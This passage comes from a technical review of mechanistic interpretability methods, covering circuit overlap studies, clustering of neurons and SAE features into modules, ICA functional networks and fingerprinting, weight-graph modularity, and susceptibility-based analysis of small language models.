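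The most extreme case is in Gemma 2, where the EAP-IG circuits for true-or-false logic and IOI were identical. A circuit in the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma has about 24 parts, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks, so two circuits can hardly differ. Matching against a catalogue entry for IOI in this form would therefore misidentify the logic circuit as IOI. However, the logic circuit may do little logic, since the two Gemma models scored only 57 and 64 per cent on a task with two possible answers.

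Researchers have sometimes treated shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm, as Merullo and colleagues did when they found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium had 78 per cent of their heads in common. Li and Subramani object that parts needed for every task would produce the same overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of the heads attended to digits in addition, to truth values in logic and to names in IOI, so it would have seemed specialised if studied on only one of these tasks.

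The parts found in only one task's circuit were rarely specific to that task either. Addition was the only clear exception. Removing the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by an average of 25 per cent on the other tasks.

The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks when EAP-IG was used for both. Recognising a circuit by structural overlap therefore requires extracting both circuits in the same way and knowing how much unrelated circuits normally overlap.

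These results may not hold for the largest models or for longer tasks. Li and Subramani did not test multi-step problems or extended writing, and they suggest that a larger model may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the other assumption by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model had to produce the target, which is essentially the job of an induction head. The words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture that matched their natural frequencies. They used ACDC, the method that removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion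 parameters. Three runs for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 across bands and 0.385 within a band. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, and in the four larger ones rare words also produced larger circuits. Someone who looked only at structure might conclude that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism.

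To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions as a universal core. They then added the connections found only in one band's circuits and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = average rise on the other conditions / rise on the original band.

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own frequency band and by 73.3 points elsewhere, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. This suggests that they do not handle only rare words, since such connections should help little with common ones. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81 per cent, in Pythia-70M, which performs poorly on the task even when intact. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

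The figures from 81 to 97 per cent apply to connections added to a shared core. Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two commoner bands, but circuits from the commoner bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

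To check that the test could detect a difference in function, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only the memorised rule, which confirmed that the rules used separate parts. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6 per cent, so the test can detect a real difference in mechanism.

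This makes the main result fairly convincing, but only for one family of small models and one kind of variation in the input. A smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94 to 99 per cent. ACDC either keeps or removes a connection at every position in the prompt, so the tests could miss two bands that use the same connection at different positions.

### Several circuits for one task

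Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits by changing the inputs. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for them deliberately. They challenge the assumption that each function has one privileged mechanism inside the model, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. Their search learns an on/off switch for every connection by minimising

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap,

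where the λs set the weight of each term. The first three terms favour circuits that get the answer right, use few connections and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses.

For IOI in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name on every test prompt. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections in either, or 4.1 per cent. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this scheme, so random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many. On eight other benchmarks, the pairs overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent and every circuit scored at least 91 per cent.

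These results show that very different subgraphs can do the task in isolation, but they are weaker evidence that the intact model uses each of them as a separate mechanism. When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. The second circuit therefore did not simply carry on with the task. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first are essential, in which case the circuits have a common core, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

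Further evidence of a core comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran the search 20 times and found 11 connections in every resulting circuit. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 connections alone scored over 90 per cent, and just three of them scored 86.7 per cent. These three form a path from the input through the first MLP block and then head 10.7 to the output.

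Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head described earlier. The three-connection circuit keeps the input that determines what the head writes but cuts the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head probably attends to all tokens about equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This explanation is a guess based on the head's known function. If it is right, the circuit gets the answer by a shortcut that differs from the mechanism in the 26-head account of IOI.

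Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are dispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two names. When they removed all three from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. When they barred the search from using the three connections, it found no circuit for the whole task that scored above 80 per cent, though it did find good circuits when it handled the two possible orders of the names separately. The connections that form a function's core under one definition of the task can therefore be unnecessary under a narrower one.

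How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the correct name, and by 34.0 per cent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Presumably, more subgraphs can choose between two names than can match all the model's predictions.

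Chen and colleagues also prove that different circuits for one task should exist under certain assumptions. For example, suppose five connections add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the lead of "Mary" over "John". The first connection alone gives a lead of 5, but so do the second and fifth together, or the third and fourth. Each extra connection doubles the number of possible subsets, so near-equal totals soon become unavoidable. Near-equal totals are enough because, if the correct answer leads by γ and every score changes by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same. The proof assumes that the connections' effects approximately add up, and it leaves out the model's normalisation layers. It also doesn't show which of the possible circuits the model relies on.

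### The effect on matching and on open-ended search

Template matching can falsely recognize a function when a circuit closely matches a template, particularly if the circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks that every task needs. It can also miss a familiar function when the match is poor because the search happened to recover that function through other connections.

Template-free search and baseline comparison have the second problem too. On average, about 63 per cent of the connections in two Pythia-1.4B circuits from different frequency bands appear in only one of them. For two runs on the same band, the figure is about 62 per cent. Without the repeated run, a researcher could easily mistake variation in the search for a change in what the model does. Repeated runs alone can't establish a difference in function, because a stable difference in structure may have no effect on it.

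### How far the evidence supports circuits

One response is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse, and that finer units should separate tasks that use different features inside the same block. Using neurons does make circuits more specific, but also less consistent. Li and Subramani tried SAE features in the smallest Gemma model and found nearly the same trade-off. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent for heads and MLP blocks on every task. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect, but they were no more specific.

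Li and Subramani's IOI result suggests why consistency is hard to achieve. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A fixed list of features may therefore be the wrong form for a catalogue entry, at least for this task. The evidence comes from one model and one set of SAEs, so better features could change this result.

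Better attribution would remove some of the disagreement. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC circuits scored 88 to 96 per cent on the copying task, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size scored only 2 to 15 per cent. When one method has largely missed the mechanism, its disagreement with the other is weak evidence that the model has several. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, keeping only the connections that most runs select, and testing exactly those connections. Many evaluations instead keep every connection that leaves a selected component. Doing so raised the universal core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 85 points and made an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. But Chen and colleagues found different circuits that all scored well, so more accurate attribution alone is unlikely to identify a single circuit.

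The evidence best supports comparing circuits by what they do. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the universal core, though the full circuits varied widely. This is another reason for catalogue entries to describe what heads do. Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied internal activations between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied target at least 94 per cent of the time, and copying within a band worked no better. This is good evidence that the bands share a representation as well as a level of accuracy.

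Comparing circuits by function requires prompts and known correct answers as well as a structure to examine. The transfer test worked because the researchers had these for every condition. They could also test an unfamiliar structure in a new model on known tasks, and might find that it performs a familiar function. If it failed every known task, the test would not show what the structure does or which prompts would make the model use it.

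## Grouping neurons and features that are active together

Researchers can look for modules without first choosing a task. They record a model's activity on many texts, group the neurons or features that are active on the same texts, and then work out what each group does. This doesn't require prompt pairs or correct answers, but neurons or features that are active together may not work together, so the most useful studies also ablate the groups they find.

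### Sorting neurons and texts into modules

Yu and colleagues' method, ULCMOD (unsupervised LLM cross-layer module discovery), divides a model's neurons and a collection of texts into K modules. Each module pairs a set of neurons with the texts on which those neurons are most active.

ULCMOD starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per text. Each cell holds the neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens of the text. Because some neurons have larger activations than others on every text, ULCMOD subtracts each row's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A value of 2 means the neuron's activation on that text is two standard deviations above its mean across the texts.

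This step also discards information. In the toy network described earlier, unit C is always 5, and the network can't answer "Austin" without it. Subtracting C's mean leaves zero on every input, so ULCMOD would have no basis for grouping C with A.

Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module. If module k has the neurons Uₖ and the texts Sₖ, and A(u, s) is the cell for neuron u and text s, ULCMOD computes

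ξ = Σₖ Σ A(u, s) / Σₖ |Uₖ||Sₖ|, where the inner sum covers u in Uₖ and s in Sₖ, and

B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|).

The activation modularity, ξ, is the average of all cells whose neuron and text belong to the same module. The balance score, B, is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Yu and colleagues added B because maximising ξ alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones. ULCMOD searches for the division that maximises ξ × B.

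A table of four neurons and four texts is enough to see how this works:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The correct division puts neurons 1 and 2 with texts 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4 with texts 3 and 4. All eight cells inside the modules are +1, so ξ is 1. Both modules have size 2 × 2 = 4, so B is 4 and the score is 1 × 4 = 4. If neuron 2 moves to the other module, two of the eight cells are −1 and ξ falls to (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The module sizes become 2 and 6, so B, their harmonic mean, is 3 and the score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

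A real model has too many possible divisions to try them all. ULCMOD's search algorithm, IterD, starts with a rough division, such as one produced by K-means, a standard clustering method. It keeps the groups of texts fixed, tries each neuron in every module and leaves it where the score is highest. Then it keeps the neurons fixed and does the same with the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves. In the example, IterD would compare the scores 1.5 and 4 and move neuron 2 back. The search can still miss the best division, because it stops when no single move improves the score.

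### Results on Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues tested ULCMOD on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 7,000 texts to find the modules. They compared it with K-means and several other clustering methods, including spectral clustering, which groups neurons by using a graph of their similarities. These are the results for ten modules, with the score ξ × B in millions:

| Model | Score: K-means | Score: spectral | Score: ULCMOD | Accuracy: K-means | Accuracy: spectral | Accuracy: ULCMOD |
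|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.7 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| 3B | 12.9 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 69.1% | 49.1% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 13.1 | 1.3 | 25.2 | 70.7% | 61.4% | 75.4% |

ULCMOD's lead on the score is unsurprising, since the other methods aren't designed to maximise it. The accuracy figures come from a separate test that Yu and colleagues call informativeness. They represent each text by the average activity of each of the K modules, then train a linear classifier to predict the text's category from those averages. Across all model sizes, numbers of modules and classifiers, ULCMOD beat the best alternative, often by a small margin, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

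The informativeness test also depends on known categories. Yu and colleagues drew equal numbers of texts from seven categories (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing) and discarded any text that fitted more than one. A module for something outside these categories could be real and still add nothing to the accuracy. Although the search is template-free, modules do well on the test mostly when they match functions people have already named.

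To label the modules, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that activated each module most strongly and asked what the texts had in common. One set of five labels included competitive programming problems, creative writing, text in languages other than English, and short, direct queries. The last label describes the form of the text more than any computation. The researchers did not ablate the modules, so it is unclear whether the model they studied uses the neurons in the programming module to write programs.

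### The penalty on small modules

The balance score, B, strongly penalizes small modules. In an example calculated for this reference, 100 neurons and 100 texts are split into two modules. An even split gives two modules of size 50 × 50 = 2,500, so B is 2,500. If one module has only two neurons and two texts, the sizes are 2 × 2 = 4 and 98 × 98 = 9,604, and B is about 8. The split with the small module would need a mean activation more than 300 times as high to score higher.

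That is practically impossible, even if the small module is real. Suppose its two neurons are active on its two texts and have the same low activation on the other 98. After normalisation, the four cells inside the module have a value of 7 and the neurons' other cells are about −0.14. If all other neurons average out to zero, separating the small module gives a ξ of 0.0029. An even split with the module inside one half gives almost the same ξ, because it also includes the four strong cells. The balance score then favours the even split by a factor of about 300.

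Asking for more modules doesn't solve this at realistic sizes. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so with 7,000 texts, an exactly even split into ten modules would have a B of about 37.1 million. Including one module with 100 neurons and ten texts would reduce B to about 10,000. The modules that ULCMOD found in this model had a B of 35.9 million, so they were almost as even as possible. The model's own functions are very unlikely to be so similar in size. A capability that uses few neurons on few inputs would most likely be hidden in one of the large modules.

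### Separating mixed signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) splits mixed signals into the sources that produced them. Neuroscientists apply it to functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen at many points in the brain. They assume that the signal at each point is a weighted sum of the activity of several brain networks, and use ICA to estimate both the activity and the weights. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to the outputs of MLP blocks, with successive tokens in place of moments in time.

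In matrix form, X = AS, where X holds the recorded signals, S the unknown sources and A the weights. Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, produce the signals of three neurons:

x₁ = 3s₁

x₂ = 2s₁ + 0.1s₂

x₃ = 0.2s₁ + 4s₂

ICA receives only the three signals. A sum of independent signals usually has a more bell-shaped distribution than the signals themselves, so ICA looks for combinations of x₁, x₂ and x₃ whose distributions are as far from bell-shaped as possible. If this works, it recovers the weights and, apart from their scale, s₁ and s₂. If we ignore weights below 1, neurons 1 and 2 form the network for s₁, and neuron 3 forms the network for s₂. A functional network here is a set of neurons whose activity follows a common source. ICA allows one neuron to belong to several networks and is not biased toward networks of equal size.

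Liu and colleagues count each number in an MLP block's output vector as a neuron, which gives GPT-2 a total of 9,216. They used ICA to find ten networks of neurons in a GPT-2 model trained to sort news articles by topic. Ablating one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy from 86.1 to 57.5 per cent, but ablating another with 72 neurons only reduced it to 84.7 per cent. Ablating all ten networks, which contain less than 2 per cent of the neurons, reduced accuracy to 55.6 per cent, while ablating a random 15 per cent of neurons only reduced it to 84.9 per cent.

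It is less clear that these networks are modules. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing ten networks reduced accuracy on the same news task from 71.9 per cent to zero, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues report that the larger models could no longer produce coherent, relevant text. As with the nodes that S³martCirc selects, the model may need these neurons for any text. Liu and colleagues did not run a random control for the larger models, and they did not test for double dissociation.

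The networks also recurred less often in larger models. Liu and colleagues first extracted ten networks, called templates, from 100 texts combined. They then analysed 100 other texts individually and counted the networks that shared more than 20 per cent of their neurons with a template. They did this for ten templates on each of four kinds of text, which gave 40 combinations. GPT-2 had at least one match in 39 combinations, Qwen2.5-3B in 17 and ChatGLM3-6B in only six. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks, so ten are too few for a short text, but unstable networks would also produce this result.

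Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, note that brain studies usually apply ICA to at most 100,000 measurement points, whereas a model with 6 or 7 billion parameters can have millions of neurons. They therefore analysed each layer separately, so their method cannot find a network that spans several layers, as the Dallas circuit does. They also tested different numbers of components, each time removing the neurons that belonged to no network. The pruned model predicted text best with 128 or 256 components and became worse with 512, possibly because ICA had failed to converge.

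### From functional networks to fingerprints

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compare models' functional networks to check whether a supposedly new model is a modified copy of an existing one. They run both models on the same ten texts and extract 64 networks from each model. They average the activity of each network's neurons at every token to get a curve over the text. They then compare each curve from one model with each curve from the other by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. For example, the curves (1, 2, 5, 3) and (10, 20, 90, 40) have a correlation of 1 because their values have the same rank order. The fingerprint score is the highest average correlation among the 64 × 64 pairs.

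LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Llemma, a mathematical model made by training LLaMA2 on a further 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.83 against the chat version. Two models with the same architecture that other developers trained from scratch scored only 0.30 and 0.21. The method also works between models of different shapes. Solar-10.7B, which extends Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers, scored 0.57 against the original.

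However, the margin can be small. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 with its smaller relative Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.38 with LLaMA3-8B, a model from a different company. Further training also affects the score unpredictably. Vicuna was trained on only 370 million additional tokens but scored 0.60, well below Llemma. Because the score is the highest of 4,096 correlations, unrelated models are likely to have at least one pair of networks that look somewhat alike.

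Extracting these networks is template-free search, but comparing a new model's networks with stored networks from an old model is template matching. This matching can identify a model's ancestry but not what any network does, because the curves of two networks can rise and fall together whatever the networks compute. A network with no counterpart in a related model would be a natural place to look for a new capability. But Liu and colleagues report only the best match for each pair of models, which doesn't show which networks lack a counterpart. A low best match is also normal between unrelated models, so it isn't enough to suggest a new capability.

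### Grouping neurons by their effect

Neurons can also be grouped by how much they affect the output instead of how active they are. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, do this for Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of each prompt, they give every MLP neuron the score

a = |h × ∂ log p/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. A neuron needs both a nonzero activation and an influence on the prediction to score above zero. In the toy network, B would score zero because its weight is zero, whereas A and C would both score above zero on prompts about Texas.

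For 10 million prompts, the researchers recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then connected two neurons in a graph if the number of prompts on which both appeared was at least eight standard deviations above what chance would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1 per cent of the prompts should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so they would need roughly 1,250 coincidences to be connected. The Leiden algorithm then split the graph into closely connected groups, which the researchers call communities.

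This procedure is much less likely than ULCMOD to miss small modules. Two neurons that are active on only five of the 10 million prompts, always together, would still pass, because five is the minimum count and they would almost never be active together by chance. However, the search favours some familiar functions, because Shilov and colleagues added 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on a few neurons.

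The researchers tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community is necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's predictions. It is sufficient if the predictions stay nearly the same when the researchers remove all the other MLP neurons in the layers under test, except for 17 "always on" neurons. These neurons rank among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of prompts and belong to no community. The toy network's unit C would be one of them. The researchers also checked that removing all the layers' MLP neurons except the always-on ones changes the predictions. Otherwise any community would appear sufficient in a layer that the model doesn't need for the prompt.

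One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others compensated, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

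Other communities choose between "is" and "are", close brackets, copy names from earlier in the prompt or add numbers. One community of 42 neurons contributes to multiplication in several settings, including prime factorisation and the conversion of kilometres to miles. These examples show template-free search finding parts that work together, although a researcher could easily have thought to test for most of these functions.

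The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the test prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3 per cent. The remaining prompts may involve computations that use more than 128 neurons, the maximum size of a community. The method also omits attention heads and scores neurons only at the last token, so it would miss steps that the model completes earlier in the prompt. The 90 per cent of prompts without an explanation could easily involve an undetected capability, but they could also involve a great deal of ordinary language processing.

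### Modules made of learned features

SAE features can replace neurons in these methods. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group the features that are active together on a single prompt. They mainly use Gemma 2 2B and existing SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. In each layer, they keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token. They connect features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt correlate above 0.9, and drop features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. Each connected set that remains is a candidate module.

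Features that represent different things can easily have a correlation above 0.9. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, even if one represents the country and the other capital letters. Deng and colleagues therefore ablated the candidates and found that usually only two or three had a large effect on the output.

For the capital of China, Gemma originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. After the researchers ablated a module that they associated with China, its most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The model was still naming capitals but had lost the country. They then tried to steer it to specific wrong answers by ablating one module and amplifying another. Asked for the language of China, it answered "English" when they replaced the China module with the one for Nigeria. The table gives the average success rates for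 replacing the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as "capital of") or both:

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are convincing evidence that these modules carry separate pieces of information the model can combine. Deng and colleagues also report that ablating a module often left performance on other tasks intact. The method did much worse on verbs, where steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked.

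Although the grouping is automatic, the researchers had to choose the right modules from the candidates. For countries, they selected the ones whose removal changed the answers in the expected way. For translation and verbs, no single module did this, so they combined several that seemed relevant. Both choices required knowing what the prompt was about. With an unfamiliar capability, a researcher could still see which modules have large effects but wouldn't know what change to look for.

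### Groups that recur across circuits

A large collection of prompts may contain many behaviours that nobody has listed. In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features and introduced an automatic pipeline that clustered them without using named tasks. It found thousands of circuits and the behaviours they produce. One cluster concerned increasing sequences, such as numbered items. Shilov and colleagues regard the pipeline as a close precedent for their search.

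Each of these circuits can contain hundreds of features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) looks for smaller groups of features that recur within them. It describes each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by its activation in each. The distance between two features is the least movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where each movement is the amount of weight moved multiplied by the distance between the contexts. Suppose one feature has half its weight on context p and half on q, while another has half on p and half on r. If the distance from q to r is 4, the half on p stays where it is and the half on q moves to r, so the features are 0.5 × 4 = 2 apart.

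Cao and colleagues use these distances to merge similar features within each circuit. They then look for features that are repeatedly merged across circuits that perform a similar task. For the increasing sequences, this gave one group that recognises opening brackets and another that they identify as induction features. One of the induction features activates on "03" when "02" has appeared earlier in the text.

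Grouping features this way could find reusable parts of otherwise different circuits, but so far only a few examples support it. The distance between features depends on where they are active, so two features with different effects on the output may end up in the same group. Recognising the induction features also required an existing catalogue entry, so a group with a new function would be much harder to name, even though it would form just as easily.

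### Clustering the continuations of a prompt

Most circuit methods explain why a model gives one chosen answer. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) instead samples many continuations of the same prompt and clusters them by both their meaning and the features that contributed to them, with an adjustable weight on each.

For example, a model might respond to a medical question with "see a doctor" or "please consult a physician". Clustering by meaning would group these answers together. Clustering by mechanism could separate them if one came mainly from features about illness and the other from features about refusing requests. The paper reports causal evidence for whole clusters. The approach could reveal that a model reaches the same answer in an unexpected way.

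The method still needs a prompt on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour. If a continuation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 continuations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. A capability that depends on a trigger missing from the prompt may be much less likely than that to appear.

### When a dictionary of features becomes a catalogue

Training an SAE is a template-free search for individual features, because nobody specifies what the features should represent. Once people have labelled the features, they can use them as a catalogue. Looking for activity in features labelled "deception" is then template matching. It has the same limits as testing attention heads for induction, and it also depends on the label being right.

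Researchers can still use a labelled dictionary for template-free search if they ignore the labels. Deng and colleagues used public records of how often each feature is active, but they formed their modules from activity alone. In the modules they obtained from prompts about Spain, no feature description mentioned Spain, so a keyword search would have missed them.

Labels are also hard to transfer to a new dictionary, even within one model. Cao and colleagues matched features between layers of Gemma 2 2B and asked a language model whether the members of each pair had similar meanings. Of the pairs matched by their method, 58.6 per cent were rated as similar between layers 12 and 13, but only 34.8 per cent between layers 0 and 25. The older methods they tested did worse. Transferring labels to a different model is probably no easier, so researchers may have to label much of a new dictionary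 from scratch.

Reusing an old dictionary after training the model further saves work, but it makes new features harder to find because the dictionary may have no direction for them. Training a new dictionary helps only if the text used to train it activates the capability.

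## Finding modules through the weights

A model's weights stay the same whatever text it processes, so they must store even the capabilities that no test text activates. For this reason, researchers have searched for modules by dividing the network into groups of strongly connected neurons, by measuring how its predictions respond to small changes in the weights, and by splitting the weights themselves into parts. The second and third approaches still require text to determine which pieces belong together.

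### Dividing the graph of weights

The oldest approach treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. Groups of neurons with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them are candidate modules.

Any graph can be divided somehow, so the early clusterability studies, from around 2020, compared trained networks with shuffled ones, which have the same weights in random positions. Suppose that in a trained network, neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 3, and the other two are 1. Splitting the network into {A, C} and {B, D} cuts 2 of the 8 units of weight, or 25 per cent. If a shuffle puts both large weights on A's connections, the best split into pairs cuts 4 units, or 50 per cent. The trained network divides more cleanly, but two of the six ways to arrange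 these weights also give 25 per cent, so the result could easily be chance. The comparison is more informative in larger networks.

A newer method also counts the modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, group the neurons in a layer that read from the same sources. They list each neuron's incoming weights as absolute values, scale the list to unit length and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of neurons. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph's Laplacian is

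L = I − D⁻¹S.

The number of separate groups equals the number of zero eigenvalues of L. In practice these are only close to zero, so Qian and colleagues sort all the eigenvalues and look for the largest jump. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 read only from one input, and neurons 3 and 4 only from another. The similarities are 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, so each row of the similarity matrix sums to 2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two modules. If all four neurons read from the same inputs in the same proportions, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and there is one module.

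Qian and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. A modular network would have four separate channels. Four clear clusters appeared only when they added random noise to the activations that grew with the activation. Ordinary training and noise of constant size did not produce separate channels.

The mathematics for a single hidden layer suggests why. The noise increases the expected squared error by

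σ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where W is a weight leaving a hidden neuron, h is that neuron's activation, σ sets the strength of the noise and α sets how quickly the noise grows with activation. When α is 0, the activations drop out and only a penalty on squared weights remains, which is a standard part of training. This penalty does not change if the network mixes its channels. An early layer can blend the four inputs and a later layer can separate them again at no extra cost, and far more solutions of this kind exist than modular ones.

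A network can perform four independent functions while its weight graph looks like a single module. Finding no separate modules in the weights is therefore almost no evidence that a network lacks separate functions. Stronger noise during training produced cleaner modules but less accurate networks, so developers have a reason not to train large models this way.

Graph clustering needs no text, so it could find an inactive module as easily as an active one if the module had its own neurons. Such a module is unlikely in a language model, where many features share the same neurons. For the same reason, clustering would miss the modules that Saha and colleagues found by removing subspaces. It also couldn't distinguish a new function from a known function on unfamiliar neurons, because a cluster of weights comes with no examples of when the model uses it.

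### Responses to small changes in the weights

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, move a model's weights slightly and record which predictions suffer. They compare this to spectroscopy, in which scientists infer a material's structure from its response to light. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y that follows a context x, the response is the susceptibility

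χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

Here w is a set of weights close to the trained ones. The first quantity, φ_C(w), is the rise in the model's average loss when only C's weights have moved. The loss on this token is ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x, w), and L(w) is the average loss over all tokens. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose that in three nearby settings of C's weights, φ_C is 0, 1 and 2, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0, 3 and 6. The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, (0 + 3 + 12)/3 − 1 × 3 = 2, so the susceptibility is −2. Disturbing C therefore damages this prediction more than it damages the average prediction. If the excess had been 3 in all three settings, the susceptibility would be zero.

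Most random changes to the weights would simply ruin the model, so the researchers choose nearby settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This procedure starts from the trained weights, w\*, and takes many small steps that tend to lower the loss, with random noise added to each. It also pulls the weights back towards w\*. Over time it visits each setting with a probability proportional to

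exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where nβ and γ set how strongly the loss and the distance from w\* count. For Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, the researchers used four runs of 100 samples each.

They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 contexts, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. Each context has 32 values, one per component, which serve as its coordinates. The researchers connected each context to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger edges to closer ones, and looked for sets of contexts with low conductance:

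conductance = weight of edges leaving the set / total degree of the set.

A node's degree is the total weight of its edges. If 10 units of edge weight leave a set whose total degree is 100, the conductance is 0.1. A random set has a conductance of about 1, because almost all its edges lead elsewhere. (For a set that holds more than half of the total degree, the denominator is the degree of the remaining nodes.)

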